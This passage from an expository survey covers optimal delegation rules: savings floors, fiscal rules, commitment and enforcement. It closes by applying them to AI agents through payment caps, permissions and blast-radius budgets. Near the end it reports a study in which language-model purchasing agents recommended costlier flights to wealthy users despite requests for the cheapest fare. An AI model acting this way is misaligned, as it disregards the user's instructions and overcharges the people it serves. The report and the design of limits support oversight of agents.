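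Even precise measurement does not always achieve the full-information optimum. In Halac and Yared's model, society observes the policy exactly and can work out the slack from the inflation rate, so the model belongs in the bottom-right cell. The best combined rule still falls slightly short because society can deter the bank only with limited punishments that also hurt society.

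## Limits on what the agent will want to do later

The problem between headquarters and its manager can also arise within one person. Someone who expects to be tempted next year may want to limit now what she can do then. But if she fixes every later choice now, she cannot respond to anything she learns later. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, treat this as a delegation problem in which today's self is the principal and next year's self is the agent.

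### A floor on savings

Suppose a woman has $80,000 to divide between spending next year, c, and saving for retirement, k. Next year she will learn how pressing her needs are, which θ measures. A broken boiler would raise θ, for example. Nobody else can verify θ, so she cannot sign a contract that depends on it. The two selves value a division of the money as follows:

today's self: θU(c) + W(k)

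next year's self: θU(c) + βW(k)

U and W are the benefits of spending and saving, and β lies between 0 and 1, with a lower β meaning a stronger temptation to spend. The selves disagree only about the weight on retirement. Dividing the second payoff by β changes none of her choices and gives (θ/β)U(c) + W(k). Next year's self therefore spends what today's self would want her to spend if the need were θ/β, which is a quarter larger than θ when β is 0.8.

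A minimum-savings rule requires k to be at least some amount. Because the total is fixed, this is also a cap on spending. If the cap binds for some needs but not all, the best one starts to bind at the need θp that satisfies

θp/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θp].

The left side is the need at which today's self would choose to spend exactly the capped amount. The right side is the average need when the cap binds. The averaging condition for the manager's budget had the same form.

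Suppose the need is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and β = 0.8. The average need above θp is (θp + 2)/2, so the condition becomes θp/0.8 = (θp + 2)/2, which gives θp = 4/3. The cap binds for two thirds of possible needs. It equals what today's self would choose for a need of 5/3, halfway between 4/3 and 2.

The threshold does not depend on U and W, but the dollar amounts do. If U and W are both logarithms, today's self wants to spend a fraction θ/(1 + θ) of the money. The original calculations below follow from this case.

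| Need θ | Spending today's self wants | Spending with no limit | Spending with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $44,400 | $44,400 |
| 4/3 | $45,700 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 5/3 | $50,000 | $54,100 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $53,300 | $57,100 | $50,000 |

The best rule is to save at least $30,000. Today's self would need an extra $230 under this rule to be as well off as if she could tie spending to the need. She would need about $470 with no limit, and about $360 with spending fixed at $48,000, the best single amount.

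The cap tightens as temptation grows. It is about $51,600 when β is 0.9. Once β falls to two thirds, the cap binds whatever her need is, so she does best to fix her spending at $48,000.

She can impose this rule on herself without help from an employer or a government. Amador and colleagues point out that she can put the minimum into an account that pays the same interest but stays locked until retirement. They also apply the model to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. In that case, the floor on savings becomes a cap on public spending.

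### Why the highest needs share one limit

In the example, today's self would never want to spend more than $53,300, the amount that suits the highest possible need. Next year's self wants more than that whenever the need exceeds 1.6, so no possible need would justify her choice to today's self. When the need is 1.6 or less, she wants an amount that some higher need would justify.

A rule that distinguished among needs above 1.6 would have to allow more spending for the higher ones, because next year's self would not report a high need in order to spend less. But she would already be overspending in all of these cases, so today's self gains nothing from letting her spend more. Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule gives the highest needs the same spending, whatever the distribution, as long as the need has an upper bound. They also show that this pooling extends to lower needs, where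 the two selves disagree less sharply. In the example, it starts at 4/3 rather than 1.6.

The upper bound on needs matters. Suppose instead that needs have no upper bound, and that the probability of a need greater than θ falls in proportion to θ^(−a), as in a Pareto distribution. With β = 0.8, the best rule fixes one amount for everyone if a is 5 or more. If a is less than 5, the best rule imposes no limit, because very large needs are common enough that any cap would do more harm than good.

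### When the floor is the whole rule

Pooling at the top leaves open what should happen below the threshold. Today's self might prefer to forbid some middling amounts as well. Amador and colleagues show that a minimum-savings rule is optimal if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises towards θp,

where F is the cumulative distribution of the need and f its density. For a smooth density this means that θf′(θ)/f(θ) must be at least −(2 − β)/(1 − β). With β = 0.8 the bound is −6, so the density may fall by up to 6 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the need. With β = 0.5 it may fall by only 3 per cent. A uniform or rising density always passes.

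As with headquarters, this is because a gap helps only if the lower needs in the affected range are sufficiently more common than the higher ones. When the condition for a savings floor to be best fails, some more complicated rule beats every floor, and it may even require her to waste money.

In a second version of the model, she can resist temptation rather than give in completely. Resisting is unpleasant, so a floor also spares her some of that effort. If the strength of the temptation and how unpleasant it is to resist are both known, a simple floor is optimal under a slightly weaker condition than before.

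### When today's need predicts tomorrow's

If a new need arises each year and is independent of earlier ones, the same kind of floor is best every year. But needs often persist, particularly for governments. A country in a recession this year is more likely than usual to be in one next year.

Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, study a government that is tempted to overspend in every period and whose need for spending is either low or high. They compare the best rule set permanently at the start with the rule the government would choose anew each period, before it learns that period's need. The two rules are the same when needs are independent across periods but differ when needs persist.

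A three-period example shows why. As in Halac and Yared, the need is 2 or 3, β is 0.6, the discount factor is 0.9 and utility is logarithmic. Suppose also that each period's need has a 75 per cent chance of matching the last one. The results for this degree of persistence are an original calculation. Given the temptation, the two needs are close enough that the best rule for the second period fixes the same savings rate for both.

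If the first need was high, a government choosing afresh would set the second-period savings rate at 46.2 per cent of its remaining resources. Suppose the original rule had set it at 45.2 per cent instead. A government that truly had a high need in the first period loses 0.0010 in expected utility, because the new rate is only slightly below its best rate. A government that had a low need and falsely reported a high one loses 0.0053. It expects lower needs in the second period, so it would like to save 48.7 per cent, which is further from the looser rule's rate.

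The prospect of a loose rule discourages a low-need government from claiming high need, and it does little harm to a government whose need really is high. Because the low-need government is less inclined to lie, the rule can require it to save more in the first period. If the needs were independent, the looser rule would harm both governments equally and would not discourage lying.

The best rule fixed at the start also depends on earlier needs. After a high first need, it sets the second-period savings rate at 45.8 per cent if the need before that was also high, and at 44.9 per cent if it was low. A low earlier need makes a low first need more likely, so there are more false claims to deter and the threat is carried out less often. After a low first need, both rules set the rate at 48.7 per cent, because there is no reason to punish a government that admits to a low need.

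With an unlimited horizon, a low need resets the rule, so earlier history no longer matters. A run of high needs makes the rule alternate between looser and tighter periods. When the rule is due to be loose in one period, it can be less loose in the next. If the government discounts the future at the market interest rate, periods without discipline can eventually push it to the maximum possible debt. If the rule were chosen afresh each period, the government would instead accumulate assets without limit.

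Halac and Yared suggest that in practice such a rule could have two debt limits. The lower limit applies in normal times, and a government can go up to the higher one by invoking an escape clause. Both limits depend on how long it has been since the government last kept to the lower one. When a loose period arrives, the government would prefer to cancel it, so the rule works only if the government cannot do so.

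They do not let later governments report on earlier ones. With two possible needs, a rule could do still better by requiring a government with a high need to report whether its predecessor had lied about having a high need. If it reports a lie, the rule sets an even lower savings rate, chosen so that the government loses nothing by telling the truth. The prospect of that lower rate makes lying less attractive to the predecessor.

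### Choosing among limits before the need is known

In the savings model, today's self has no private information when she sets the limit. A manager, however, may know something about her project before she knows exactly what it needs. Headquarters could then offer her several sets of permitted budgets, let her pick one set, and have her choose a budget from it once she learns what the project needs. Kováč and Krähmer call this sequential delegation, and they show when the principal should use such a menu to draw out the agent's early information.

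Take a manager with a known bias of $100,000. Early on, she learns only whether her project is small, with a need between zero and $500,000, or large, with a need between $500,000 and $1 million. Both are equally likely, and the need is uniform within each range. Without a menu, headquarters' best rule is a cap of $900,000, with an expected loss of 0.0087. (The numbers in this example and its variations are original calculations.)

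Now suppose headquarters offers two contracts:

- any budget from $100,000 to $400,000;
- any budget from $600,000 to $900,000.

A manager with a small project takes the first option, because the second would usually force her to spend far more than she wants and would raise her expected loss from 0.005 to 0.083. A manager with a large project takes the second option, and its floor doesn't hurt her because she never wants to spend less than $600,000. Headquarters' expected loss falls to 0.0073, the same as if it knew the project's size.

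As with the earlier menus, this works only if the manager picks her contract before she learns her exact need. If she picked afterward and needed $450,000, she would take $600,000, but once she has picked the small contract, she can have no more than $400,000.

This kind of menu works for any bias up to $250,000. At a bias of $250,000, headquarters wants to fix the budget at $250,000 for a small project and $750,000 for a large one, and a manager with a small project is indifferent between them. If her bias is $300,000, headquarters has to raise the two budgets to $300,000 and $800,000 to keep her from choosing the larger one. The expected loss is then 0.023, well below the 0.054 under the best single cap.

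A menu doesn't help headquarters when the manager's early information would not change the best cap. For a bias of $100,000, the best cap depends only on how needs above $800,000 are distributed. If the manager learns early how likely various smaller needs are, but nothing about that distribution, the best cap is still $900,000. If no gap would help either, a single interval does as well as any menu.

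### One budget for many decisions

Headquarters can also make the manager's limits depend on one another across projects. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows that when an agent faces many similar decisions, a quota on what she may claim can remove almost all of the inefficiency caused by private information.

Their simplest example has two voters and two options. Each voter favours one option, either weakly (a value of 1) or strongly (a value of 2), and the four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. The voters should choose the option with the higher total value. But with only one decision, each voter would claim to feel strongly, so they can do no better than vote and toss a coin if they disagree. In a quarter of cases a strong preference opposes a weak one, and half of those tosses give the option with the lower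 total value.

If the voters face 100 such decisions, the rule can require each voter to report each of the four preferences exactly 25 times. A voter who claims to feel strongly about something minor then has to give up a strong claim on another decision. She does best to use her strong claims on the decisions she feels strongly about, and to misreport only when the quota forces her to.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this method approaches any target that is efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would make one party better off on average without making another worse off. The method requires no payments, but preferences must be independent across decisions, and the designer must know how often each preference occurs. The share of decisions on which the quota forces a false report shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. *Comment on Jackson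 and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper on the number of false reports and confirms that the main theorem holds.

For the manager with a constant bias, headquarters can fix total spending instead of setting a separate quota for each size of request. Suppose she must spend exactly $5 million on ten projects with independent needs, each uniform between zero and $1 million. As with the earlier cap on the total for two projects, a constant bias does not affect how she divides the money, so she divides it as headquarters would. Each project gets its need plus an equal share of any surplus, or minus an equal share of any shortfall.

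The remaining loss arises because the ten needs rarely add up to exactly $5 million. It is larger if she has to fund each project before she knows what later ones need, since a misjudged total then falls mostly on the last few. The table gives headquarters' expected loss per project when her bias is $250,000. (These are original calculations, which ignore the rare cases in which the formula would call for a negative budget.)

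| Rule | Ten projects | A hundred projects |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of $750,000 on each | 0.0417 | 0.0417 |
| Fixed total, all needs known before she divides it | 0.0083 | 0.0008 |
| Fixed total, needs arriving one at a time | 0.0244 | 0.0043 |

To set the total, headquarters must know the average need but not the manager's bias. But when the manager is nearly aligned, a fixed total can be worse than separate caps. With a bias of $100,000, the best separate caps lose only 0.0087 per project. If needs arrive one at a time, the fixed total does better than those caps only with 42 projects or more.

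Correlated needs also weaken the case for a cap on the total, because in a bad year every project needs more money and a fixed total cannot provide it. With ten projects, a bias of $250,000 and all needs known in advance, separate caps are better once the correlation between any two needs exceeds about 0.44.

A limit on the total is not enough if the manager's bias varies with the size of the project. If she wants too much only for large projects, she will fund them with money from small ones. A quota on each size of request prevents this, because she can no longer increase the number of large budgets.

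When decisions arrive over time, Jackson and Sonnenschein let the agent make each kind of claim only until its quota runs out. The method still comes close to the target if there are enough decisions and the agent is patient enough. An impatient agent would use up her most valuable claims early.

Impatience is also why a fixed total cannot solve the saver's problem. She already has $80,000 to divide between next year and retirement, and she still overspends next year. The manager wants too much for every project, so spending more on one leaves her less for others she also wants to fund. The saver will want too much for next year at the expense of retirement, so she needs a limit on that year's spending.

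### One supply for many agents

A fixed total can restrain one manager because she cares about all her projects, but it gives no such incentive when each request comes from a different person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks. It relied on what each healthcare facility said it needed, even though a facility has little reason to leave supplies for the next one.

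*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) models a planner that visits such recipients in turn with a limited supply. Each recipient gains from every unit up to its true demand d and loses α for every unit beyond that. A recipient's fill rate is the share of its demand that it gets. At each stage the planner maximises the expected value of the lower of two fill rates, the current recipient's and the one it expects for later recipients. It announces its rule before each request and carries forward whatever remains.

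As in the standard model, every deterministic incentive-compatible rule amounts to a set of permitted amounts from which the recipient takes its favourite. The difference is how recipients respond to a gap. If the planner permits nothing between v and u, a recipient is indifferent between the two amounts when its demand is

(v + αu)/(1 + α).

Suppose the planner forbids amounts between 0.4 and 0.6. If α is 4, excess supplies are a nuisance, and every recipient with a demand between 0.4 and 0.56 takes 0.4. The gap then saves supplies for others. If α is 0.25, every recipient with a demand between 0.44 and 0.6 takes 0.6, so most of those affected take more than they need. The planner gains nothing from the excess, which leaves less for the next recipient.

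A cap is therefore best when recipients do not much mind an excess. With two recipients, Salamat and colleagues prove that a cap is optimal for the first if α is no greater than the lowest possible value of this ratio:

(average density of demand between t and c) / (density at t),

where t and c are any two amounts within the available supply, with t below c. If the density is constant or rising, the lowest value is 1. It is lower if large demands are rarer. With a density of 2(1 − d) and enough supply for the largest possible demand, for example, α must be at most one half. They also report a counterexample in which excess is costly enough that no cap is optimal. The second recipient always gets what it asks for, up to what remains.

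Suppose two recipients have demands uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the total supply is 1, and α is at most 1. In an original calculation from the paper's model, the best cap for the first recipient is about 0.62. This leaves 0.38 for the second, or more if the first asks for less than the cap. The planner's objective, which can be at most 1, is 0.84 under this cap, 0.82 if the cap is half the supply, and 0.75 with no cap.

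With more than two recipients, the best cap or permitted set at each stage depends on the supply that remains. Salamat and colleagues provide an algorithm that approximates the best rule by allowing only amounts on a grid. In their simulations, a planner who took requests at face value could lose much more than one who accepted the restrictions needed for honest reporting. Ignoring misreporting caused the largest losses when supplies were neither very scarce nor plentiful.

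## Whether the limit will be kept: commitment and enforcement

A limit works only if both sides keep to it. Headquarters must leave the rule alone after seeing what the manager chooses (commitment), and something must stop the manager from spending more than the rule permits (enforcement). Either can fail while the other holds. A headquarters that controls the bank account can block overspending but may still cut a budget the manager was entitled to. A government may borrow more than a deficit limit allows even if parliament never amends the limit.

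### What the manager's choice gives away

If the manager has a bias of $100,000 and requests $500,000, headquarters can infer that she needs $400,000 and would then like to pay only that. If she expects that cut, she asks for $600,000 instead. Headquarters then learns to subtract $200,000, and she adds another $100,000. Her requests therefore cannot reliably reveal the exact need. If they did, headquarters would pay exactly that amount, and she would do better by requesting what she would ask for if the project were larger.

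Under the best cap, $900,000, headquarters is tempted to overrule her only when she asks for less. If she spends the full $900,000, headquarters has no reason to change the amount, because the cap already equals the average need in the cases where it binds. The promise headquarters will find hard to keep is to let her choose any amount below the cap.

If headquarters cannot promise anything, the manager's request is only advice. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that such advice reveals only which of several ranges the state lies in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrected the proof, but the theorem stands. With b = 0.1 there are at most two ranges, below and above $300,000. Headquarters pays the average need in each, which is $150,000 or $650,000. A manager who needs $300,000 wants $400,000, which is halfway between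 the two payments, so she is indifferent between them. Managers who need less prefer to report the low range, and those who need more prefer to report the high range.

In the standard model, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, a third range would not fit, because the upper two alone would take up more than 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the whole interval has length 1. Once b reaches 0.25, even two ranges do not fit, so headquarters learns nothing.

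The table compares headquarters' expected loss under different degrees of commitment. (The figures for the short list and for advice are original calculations from published formulas.)

| What headquarters can promise | Loss if b = 0.10 | Loss if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| To keep to the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.0417 |
| To choose only from a short list of budgets | 0.0113 | 0.0482 |
| To let the manager choose anything | 0.0100 | 0.0625 |
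| Nothing, so that she only advises | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |

With b = 0.1, removing the cap raises headquarters' loss by 0.0013, while losing the ability to commit raises it by 0.0221, about 17 times as much. Advice does even worse relative to full freedom when the manager is nearly aligned. With a bias of $10,000, she can distinguish seven ranges, but the loss is still 0.0033, compared with 0.0001 under full freedom.

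Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a principal generally does better to hand the decision to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the uniform case, the principal does better to give the agent full freedom whenever the advice would carry any information. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme.

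The conclusion depends on what the agent knows and on what there is to decide. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision investigates only which action suits him. If he has to persuade someone else, the listener discounts advice based on such information. In some cases this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both, and then communication beats delegation. *Accept or Reject* considers an otherwise uninformed principal who can only approve or refuse a project. Informative advice then gives the same outcome as delegation, because headquarters can follow a recommendation or ignore it but cannot reduce the amount by $100,000.

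### Keeping part of the promise

Real principals can often commit only partly. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) consider a principal that can rule out some decisions in advance but remains free to choose among the rest. In their example of academic tenure, a university commits to either promoting or dismissing a candidate at the end of a probationary period, but not to following the department's recommendation.

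With a bias of $100,000, their formula gives five budgets: $100,000, $300,000, $500,000, $700,000 and $900,000. A manager who needs between $300,000 and $500,000 recommends $500,000. Headquarters infers an average need of $400,000 and would like to pay that, but it has ruled that figure out. The two nearest budgets, $300,000 and $500,000, are equally far from $400,000, so headquarters has no reason to overrule her. If the budgets were closer together, headquarters would choose the next lower one, and she would start to exaggerate.

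This short list removes most of the loss from advice without commitment. With b = 0.25, the best list has two budgets, about $312,000 and $688,000, and does better than full freedom. But adding budgets does not always help. To keep itself from overruling her, headquarters may have to space a longer list so awkwardly that some budgets are hardly ever used.

With a different kind of partial promise, the principal loses nothing. In Han and Xiong (2026), *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment*, the principal commits to a starting figure for each message from the agent and may later revise that figure within a fixed range. Suppose headquarters may move the budget by up to $50,000 either way. To give $500,000 to a project that needs $400,000, it sets a starting figure of $550,000. It then cuts the full $50,000, leaving the manager with $500,000. If it could cut by $300,000, it would start at $800,000.

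Han and Xiong prove that a principal who sets a starting figure and a bound on its own revisions can achieve any outcome available under full commitment, provided that both parties care only about the final action and the principal's payoff is strictly concave in it. A cap in the standard model meets both conditions, and Han and Xiong apply the result to the delegation models of Melumad and Shibano and of Alonso and Matouschek. Headquarters still has to keep to the starting figure and the bound. Commercial insurers in some US states work under this kind of rule. They file a base premium, and an underwriter may adjust it by up to 25 per cent.

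The equivalence fails when the later choice concerns something other than the capped action. For example, headquarters might fix the cap but decide afterwards how often to audit the manager or how long to delay her money. Auditing and delay are separate instruments from the cap, so no starting budget is guaranteed to cancel the effect of that later decision.

### When commitment is worth nothing

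Sometimes headquarters would keep to the rule even without promising to. In Jia's example, the project needs either $400,000 or $900,000, and headquarters permits only those two budgets. When the manager takes $400,000, headquarters learns that the project needs $400,000, so it has no reason to change the budget.

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a general condition, called stable preferred strategies, under which the principal can get its best payoff without commitment. After any very small change to the principal's best rule, the agent must still have a best response that would have given the principal its best payoff under the original rule. Jia's example meets this condition because a manager who needs $400,000 clearly prefers that budget to $900,000, and moving either figure by a few dollars does not change her choice.

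The cap fails this condition. If headquarters cut every request by $1,000, the manager would ask for $1,000 more, so her original behaviour would no longer be a best response. The list of four budgets from Anesi and Seidmann's model fails too, because it leaves most managers indifferent between two budgets, and a tiny cut to the lower one would make them choose the higher one.

Hancart also offers an easier test, which checks whether the principal's best payoff changes continuously with the rule. It works only if the agent has a finite number of strategies, as the cap shows. Cutting each request by $1,000 barely affects headquarters' loss, so its payoff changes continuously, yet commitment is still worth 0.0221 when b = 0.1.

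### When the agent cannot tell how far to trust the principal

The manager may not know whether headquarters will keep its word. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) studies a principal who privately knows how tempting it will be to break a contract. In the main example, a company borrows from an investor. If it doesn't repay, a court seizes its assets and gives them to the investor, so a company with few assets has little to lose by defaulting.

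In that model, if the investor knows a company's assets, a company with at least 0.75 can credibly offer 50 per cent interest, and its payoff is 0.25. A company with only 0.24 can credibly offer at most 20 per cent, so the investor lends less and the company's payoff is 0.16. If the investor cannot tell the two companies apart, both offer 20 per cent and get 0.16, so the stronger company gains nothing from its extra assets.

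The reason is that the investor would fear default and lend less at a rate that only the stronger company would repay. The stronger company could then offer slightly less interest. The lower rate makes no difference to a company that intends to default, since it never pays the interest, but the offer would attract a smaller loan, so the weaker company would lose by making it. Li assumes that the investor draws the natural inference that only a company planning to repay would make the offer. The arrangement in which one company repays and the other defaults therefore breaks down, leaving only contracts that even the weakest company would honour. Public information about commitment helps only if it rules out the weakest type of company.

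A delegation cap does not meet the conditions of this theorem. In Li's model, the principal has the private information and offers terms that it can escape by reneging. In the standard delegation model, the manager has the private information and headquarters offers her no payment. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that a trustworthy headquarters can always benefit from being trustworthy when the manager can't see that it is, but it proves nothing about caps.

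### Planned exceptions

An escape clause sets out in advance when the parties may depart from a rule. In most delegation models it switches them to another rule that is also fixed in advance, so the principal remains fully committed. *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment* (Tangerås and Gick, 2023) studies clauses that do not specify the replacement rule. Sweden's Electricity Act, for instance, lets a network company ask the regulator to change its revenue cap if circumstances warrant a substantial increase. The regulator must then set a new cap, but the law does not fix its level.

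A clause that allows the decision to be reopened cannot help headquarters in the standard model. Headquarters could have written the resulting budgets into the original rule, and no rule does better than the cap. Tangerås and Gick therefore assume that the principal can write fewer contracts in advance than there are types of agent. They also allow payments. For example, a single contract meant for both low-cost and high-cost firms will suit neither well, so a regulator who can write only one can design it for low-cost firms and let a high-cost firm ask for a new offer.

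The drawback, as with advice, is that a firm that reveals its costs expects the regulator to use them against it in the new offer, so it sometimes misreports them. As a result, the regulator makes at most two different new offers, however many cost levels the clause covers. A vague clause is then nearly as good as a detailed one when no single cost level is very likely.

An exception to the limit can be more useful if it brings in new information. Tangerås and Gick describe a 2020 model by Halac and Yared in which, when the agent invokes the exception, the principal pays for an investigation, learns the agent's type and chooses the efficient action.

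### When the agent can break the limit

Governments are harder to stop than a manager, whose headquarters can refuse to release the money. By 2015, 92 countries had fiscal rules, up from seven in 1990, but according to the International Monetary Fund, governments comply with them only about half the time. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2022) ask what limit society should set when a government can borrow as much as it likes and the only deterrent is a penalty of limited size.

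Their government is tempted to overspend, as the saver's later self is. As in their central-bank model, the penalty hurts society too, for instance when lenders demand higher interest after a breach.

#### Why the penalty is all or nothing

One might expect a small penalty for a small breach. Halac and Yared show that this is wasteful, using the function

Q(θ) = 1 − F(θ) − (1 − β)θf(θ),

which measures the value to society of letting a government with need θ borrow slightly more. The term 1 − F(θ) appears because a rule that gives more to one government must also give more to those with greater needs, or they would misreport. The last term reflects the government's bias, which is greater when β is lower.

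Where Q falls as the need rises, society wants to shift borrowing from needier governments to less needy ones. A flat limit does this without a penalty. Where Q rises, society wants to shift borrowing towards the neediest. The most severe penalty does that best, because only a government in great need will accept it to borrow more. An intermediate penalty is worse in both cases. Graduated paperwork was useful in Ambrus and Egorov's model because headquarters cared more about a miss than the manager did, which is not the case here.

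If Q only falls, only rises, or falls up to some level of need and then rises, the best rule is a single limit with the largest available penalty for any breach. Uniform, exponential and log-normal distributions meet this condition. If a distribution doesn't, some other rule does better for at least some schedules of penalties.

#### When to let the government break it

The saver's example, with β at 0.8 and needs between 1 and 2, can be scaled up to a government with $80 billion to divide between this year and later years. The figures that follow are original calculations from the model. If all needs are equally likely and enforcement is perfect, the best limit is the same as the saver's, scaled up to $50 billion. To deter a government with the greatest need from breaking this limit, the penalty has to be as bad as losing 6 per cent of what remains for later years.

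If the worst available penalty is equivalent to losing only 3 per cent, governments with needs above about 1.79 will break that limit. Society can relax it to about $52.2 billion, which even the neediest government will keep, or set a tighter limit and accept that some governments will break it and suffer the penalty. The tighter limit restrains governments with moderate needs more, but each penalty also harms society.

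Under Halac and Yared's test, society should choose the unbroken limit if the average of Q over the governments whose spending that limit would hold down is at least as high as Q at the greatest need. When needs are uniformly distributed, Q falls as need rises throughout the range, so the average is higher and a limit of $52.2 billion is best.

Suppose that great needs are rare, with a density that falls by 8 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the need. The tightest limit that every government will keep is still $52.2 billion, because it depends only on the government with the greatest need. But only about 5 per cent of governments would want to spend more than that, so the limit has little effect. The best limit is about $43.8 billion. Governments break it about 14 per cent of the time, but society's expected loss, including the penalties, is roughly a quarter lower than under the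 $52.2 billion limit.

A well-set limit can still be breached in such a case. Halac and Yared suggest reading the rule as a limit with an escape clause that is costly to use, and they give Switzerland's debt brake as an example. The conclusion holds only if great needs are rare and the available penalties are weak. If a penalty is severe enough, society can set the same limit as it would under perfect enforcement.

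Weaker penalties call for a looser limit. If the best rule already involves some breaches, weaker penalties also lead to more breaches, because society loosens the limit by less than is needed to keep compliance unchanged. Countries with weak institutions do break their fiscal rules more often. A country that strengthens enforcement should tighten its limit at the same time.

#### Who carries out the penalty

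Halac and Yared assume that society will impose the penalty it has announced. But the penalty also hurts society, and once the government has overspent, imposing it can no longer prevent that breach. Society then has the same reason to break its commitment as a headquarters that has just learned what a project needs.

*Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (2017), an earlier version of this work, drops that assumption and requires the punishment to be worth carrying out. No outside authority enforces the rule, so the deterrent has to come from later governments, which respond to a breach by temporarily overspending. Today's government keeps to the limit because it does not want its successors to abandon theirs. Something similar happened in Chile, where the government broke the fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration went on ignoring it.

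## Whether such limits can be applied to deployed AI agents

A payment system can refuse an AI agent's purchase if it is over a limit, just as headquarters can refuse to release money to a manager. The designer therefore doesn't need the penalties that restrain a government. The designer still has to decide what to limit and how tightly, and the theory behind those decisions relies on assumptions about the agent that may not hold for software.

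An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools. It might search a catalogue, read a user's email, run code or make a payment, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. It can also hand parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents.

### What current limits measure

The simplest limit is a permission. As Bergemann and colleagues point out, a user who decides how much of a computer an agent may control is choosing a set of permitted actions, or delegation set. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) distinguishes this authorisation from capability, what the agent is technically able to do. A designer can restrict even a very capable agent by withholding tools.

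Two research designs add numerical limits. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that pay through cryptocurrency systems. Before each payment, the software runs eight checks, including a maximum payment, an overall budget and a list of permitted recipients. A payment that fails a check goes to the human owner for approval, and the owner must confirm any increase in the limits biometrically. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets ceilings for a whole working session, including one on the damage an agent could do, known in security engineering as the blast radius.

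| Limit | What it restricts | Per step or in total |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum payment (Wang) | The amount of one payment | Per step |
| Spending budget (Wang) | The sum of payments | In total |
| Permitted recipients (Wang) or action types (Muruaga) | Who receives money, or which operations the agent may use | Per step |
| Signed purchase terms (Wang) | What the buying and selling agents have agreed | Per deal |
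| Computing cost (Muruaga) | Resources used | In total |
| Blast radius (Muruaga) | Damage scores for the resources the agent uses | In total |
| Depth of delegation (Muruaga) | How many times agents may pass a task on | In total |

All of these limit actions, even the blast radius, which sounds like an outcome. The designer gives each resource a damage score before the agent starts work, and the system deducts that score before each action, whether or not any damage follows. These limits therefore belong with the standard delegation problem.

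### A purchasing agent

Suppose an employee wants an AI agent to book her flights. For each trip, the state is the lowest fare that meets her requirements. The agent has searched and knows it, but she does not. It is equally likely to lie anywhere between $100 and $500, and the agent, left to itself, books a flight that costs $100 more. If a limit leaves the agent with no acceptable flight, it refers the trip to her, much as Wang's software would, and she books the lowest fare herself. (The figures for this example are original calculations.)

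She could set a price ceiling of $400. The agent then overpays by the full $100 when the lowest fare is under $300, and by less when it is between $300 and $400. The agent refers a quarter of the trips back to her, and overpayment averages $62.50 a trip, counting referred trips as zero. Each further $100 cut in the ceiling, down to $200, saves another $25 a trip and sends her another quarter of the trips. These cuts are worthwhile only if a referral costs her less than $100 in time and trouble.

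She might instead set a total budget of $6,000 for 20 trips, which is what the lowest fares would come to on average. An agent that treats each booking as a separate task pays about $400 per trip and runs out after about 15 trips. Unlike the manager with ten projects, it has no reason to save for later trips unless its designer shows it the remaining balance and gives it a goal that covers all the trips.

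To cap the overpayment itself, the employee needs a reference price. Suppose an independent fare service can report the lowest suitable fare to within $20. She can then forbid any fare more than $20 above the reported fare. The agent always has a suitable flight to book, but it overpays by $20 on average. An exact reference price would eliminate the overpayment, as the auditor's exact measure of excess did for headquarters.

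The reference for judging a purchase has to describe what the user asked for, not what the agent bought. If the agent books business class at the usual fare, comparing that fare with other business-class fares won't reveal a problem, even if the user had little need for the bigger seat.

| Rule | What she must observe | Average overpayment | Trips left to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Nothing | $100 | None |
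| Price ceiling of $400 | The price of each booking | $62.50 | A quarter |
| Budget of $6,000 for 20 trips | The sum of all bookings, through every account | $100 until the money runs out | About the last five |
| At most $20 above a reference price | The price, and an independent fare for what she asked for | $20 | None |

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as purchasing agents in about 325,000 trials. The agents shopped for flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for 32 fictional users, half of them wealthy. For flights, every agent recommended five options from the same catalogue of 200, priced from $91 to $883. When the agents could consult a user's profile, all 13 recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users than to poor users who made the same requests. The gap in average price ranged from $13 to $198.

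Wealthier people may prefer better flights, so such a gap isn't necessarily a bias. The gap is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. With that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Some users instead asked for a flight under $200. Although nothing enforced this ceiling, the gap fell to nearly zero for most of the more capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this drop follows from the ceiling itself, because the cheapest flight cost $91 and an agent that kept to the ceiling could not have produced a gap of more than $109. The ceiling would still have let an agent charge any user up to $109 more than necessary, which a cap on overpayment would have prevented.

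### Enforcement outside the agent

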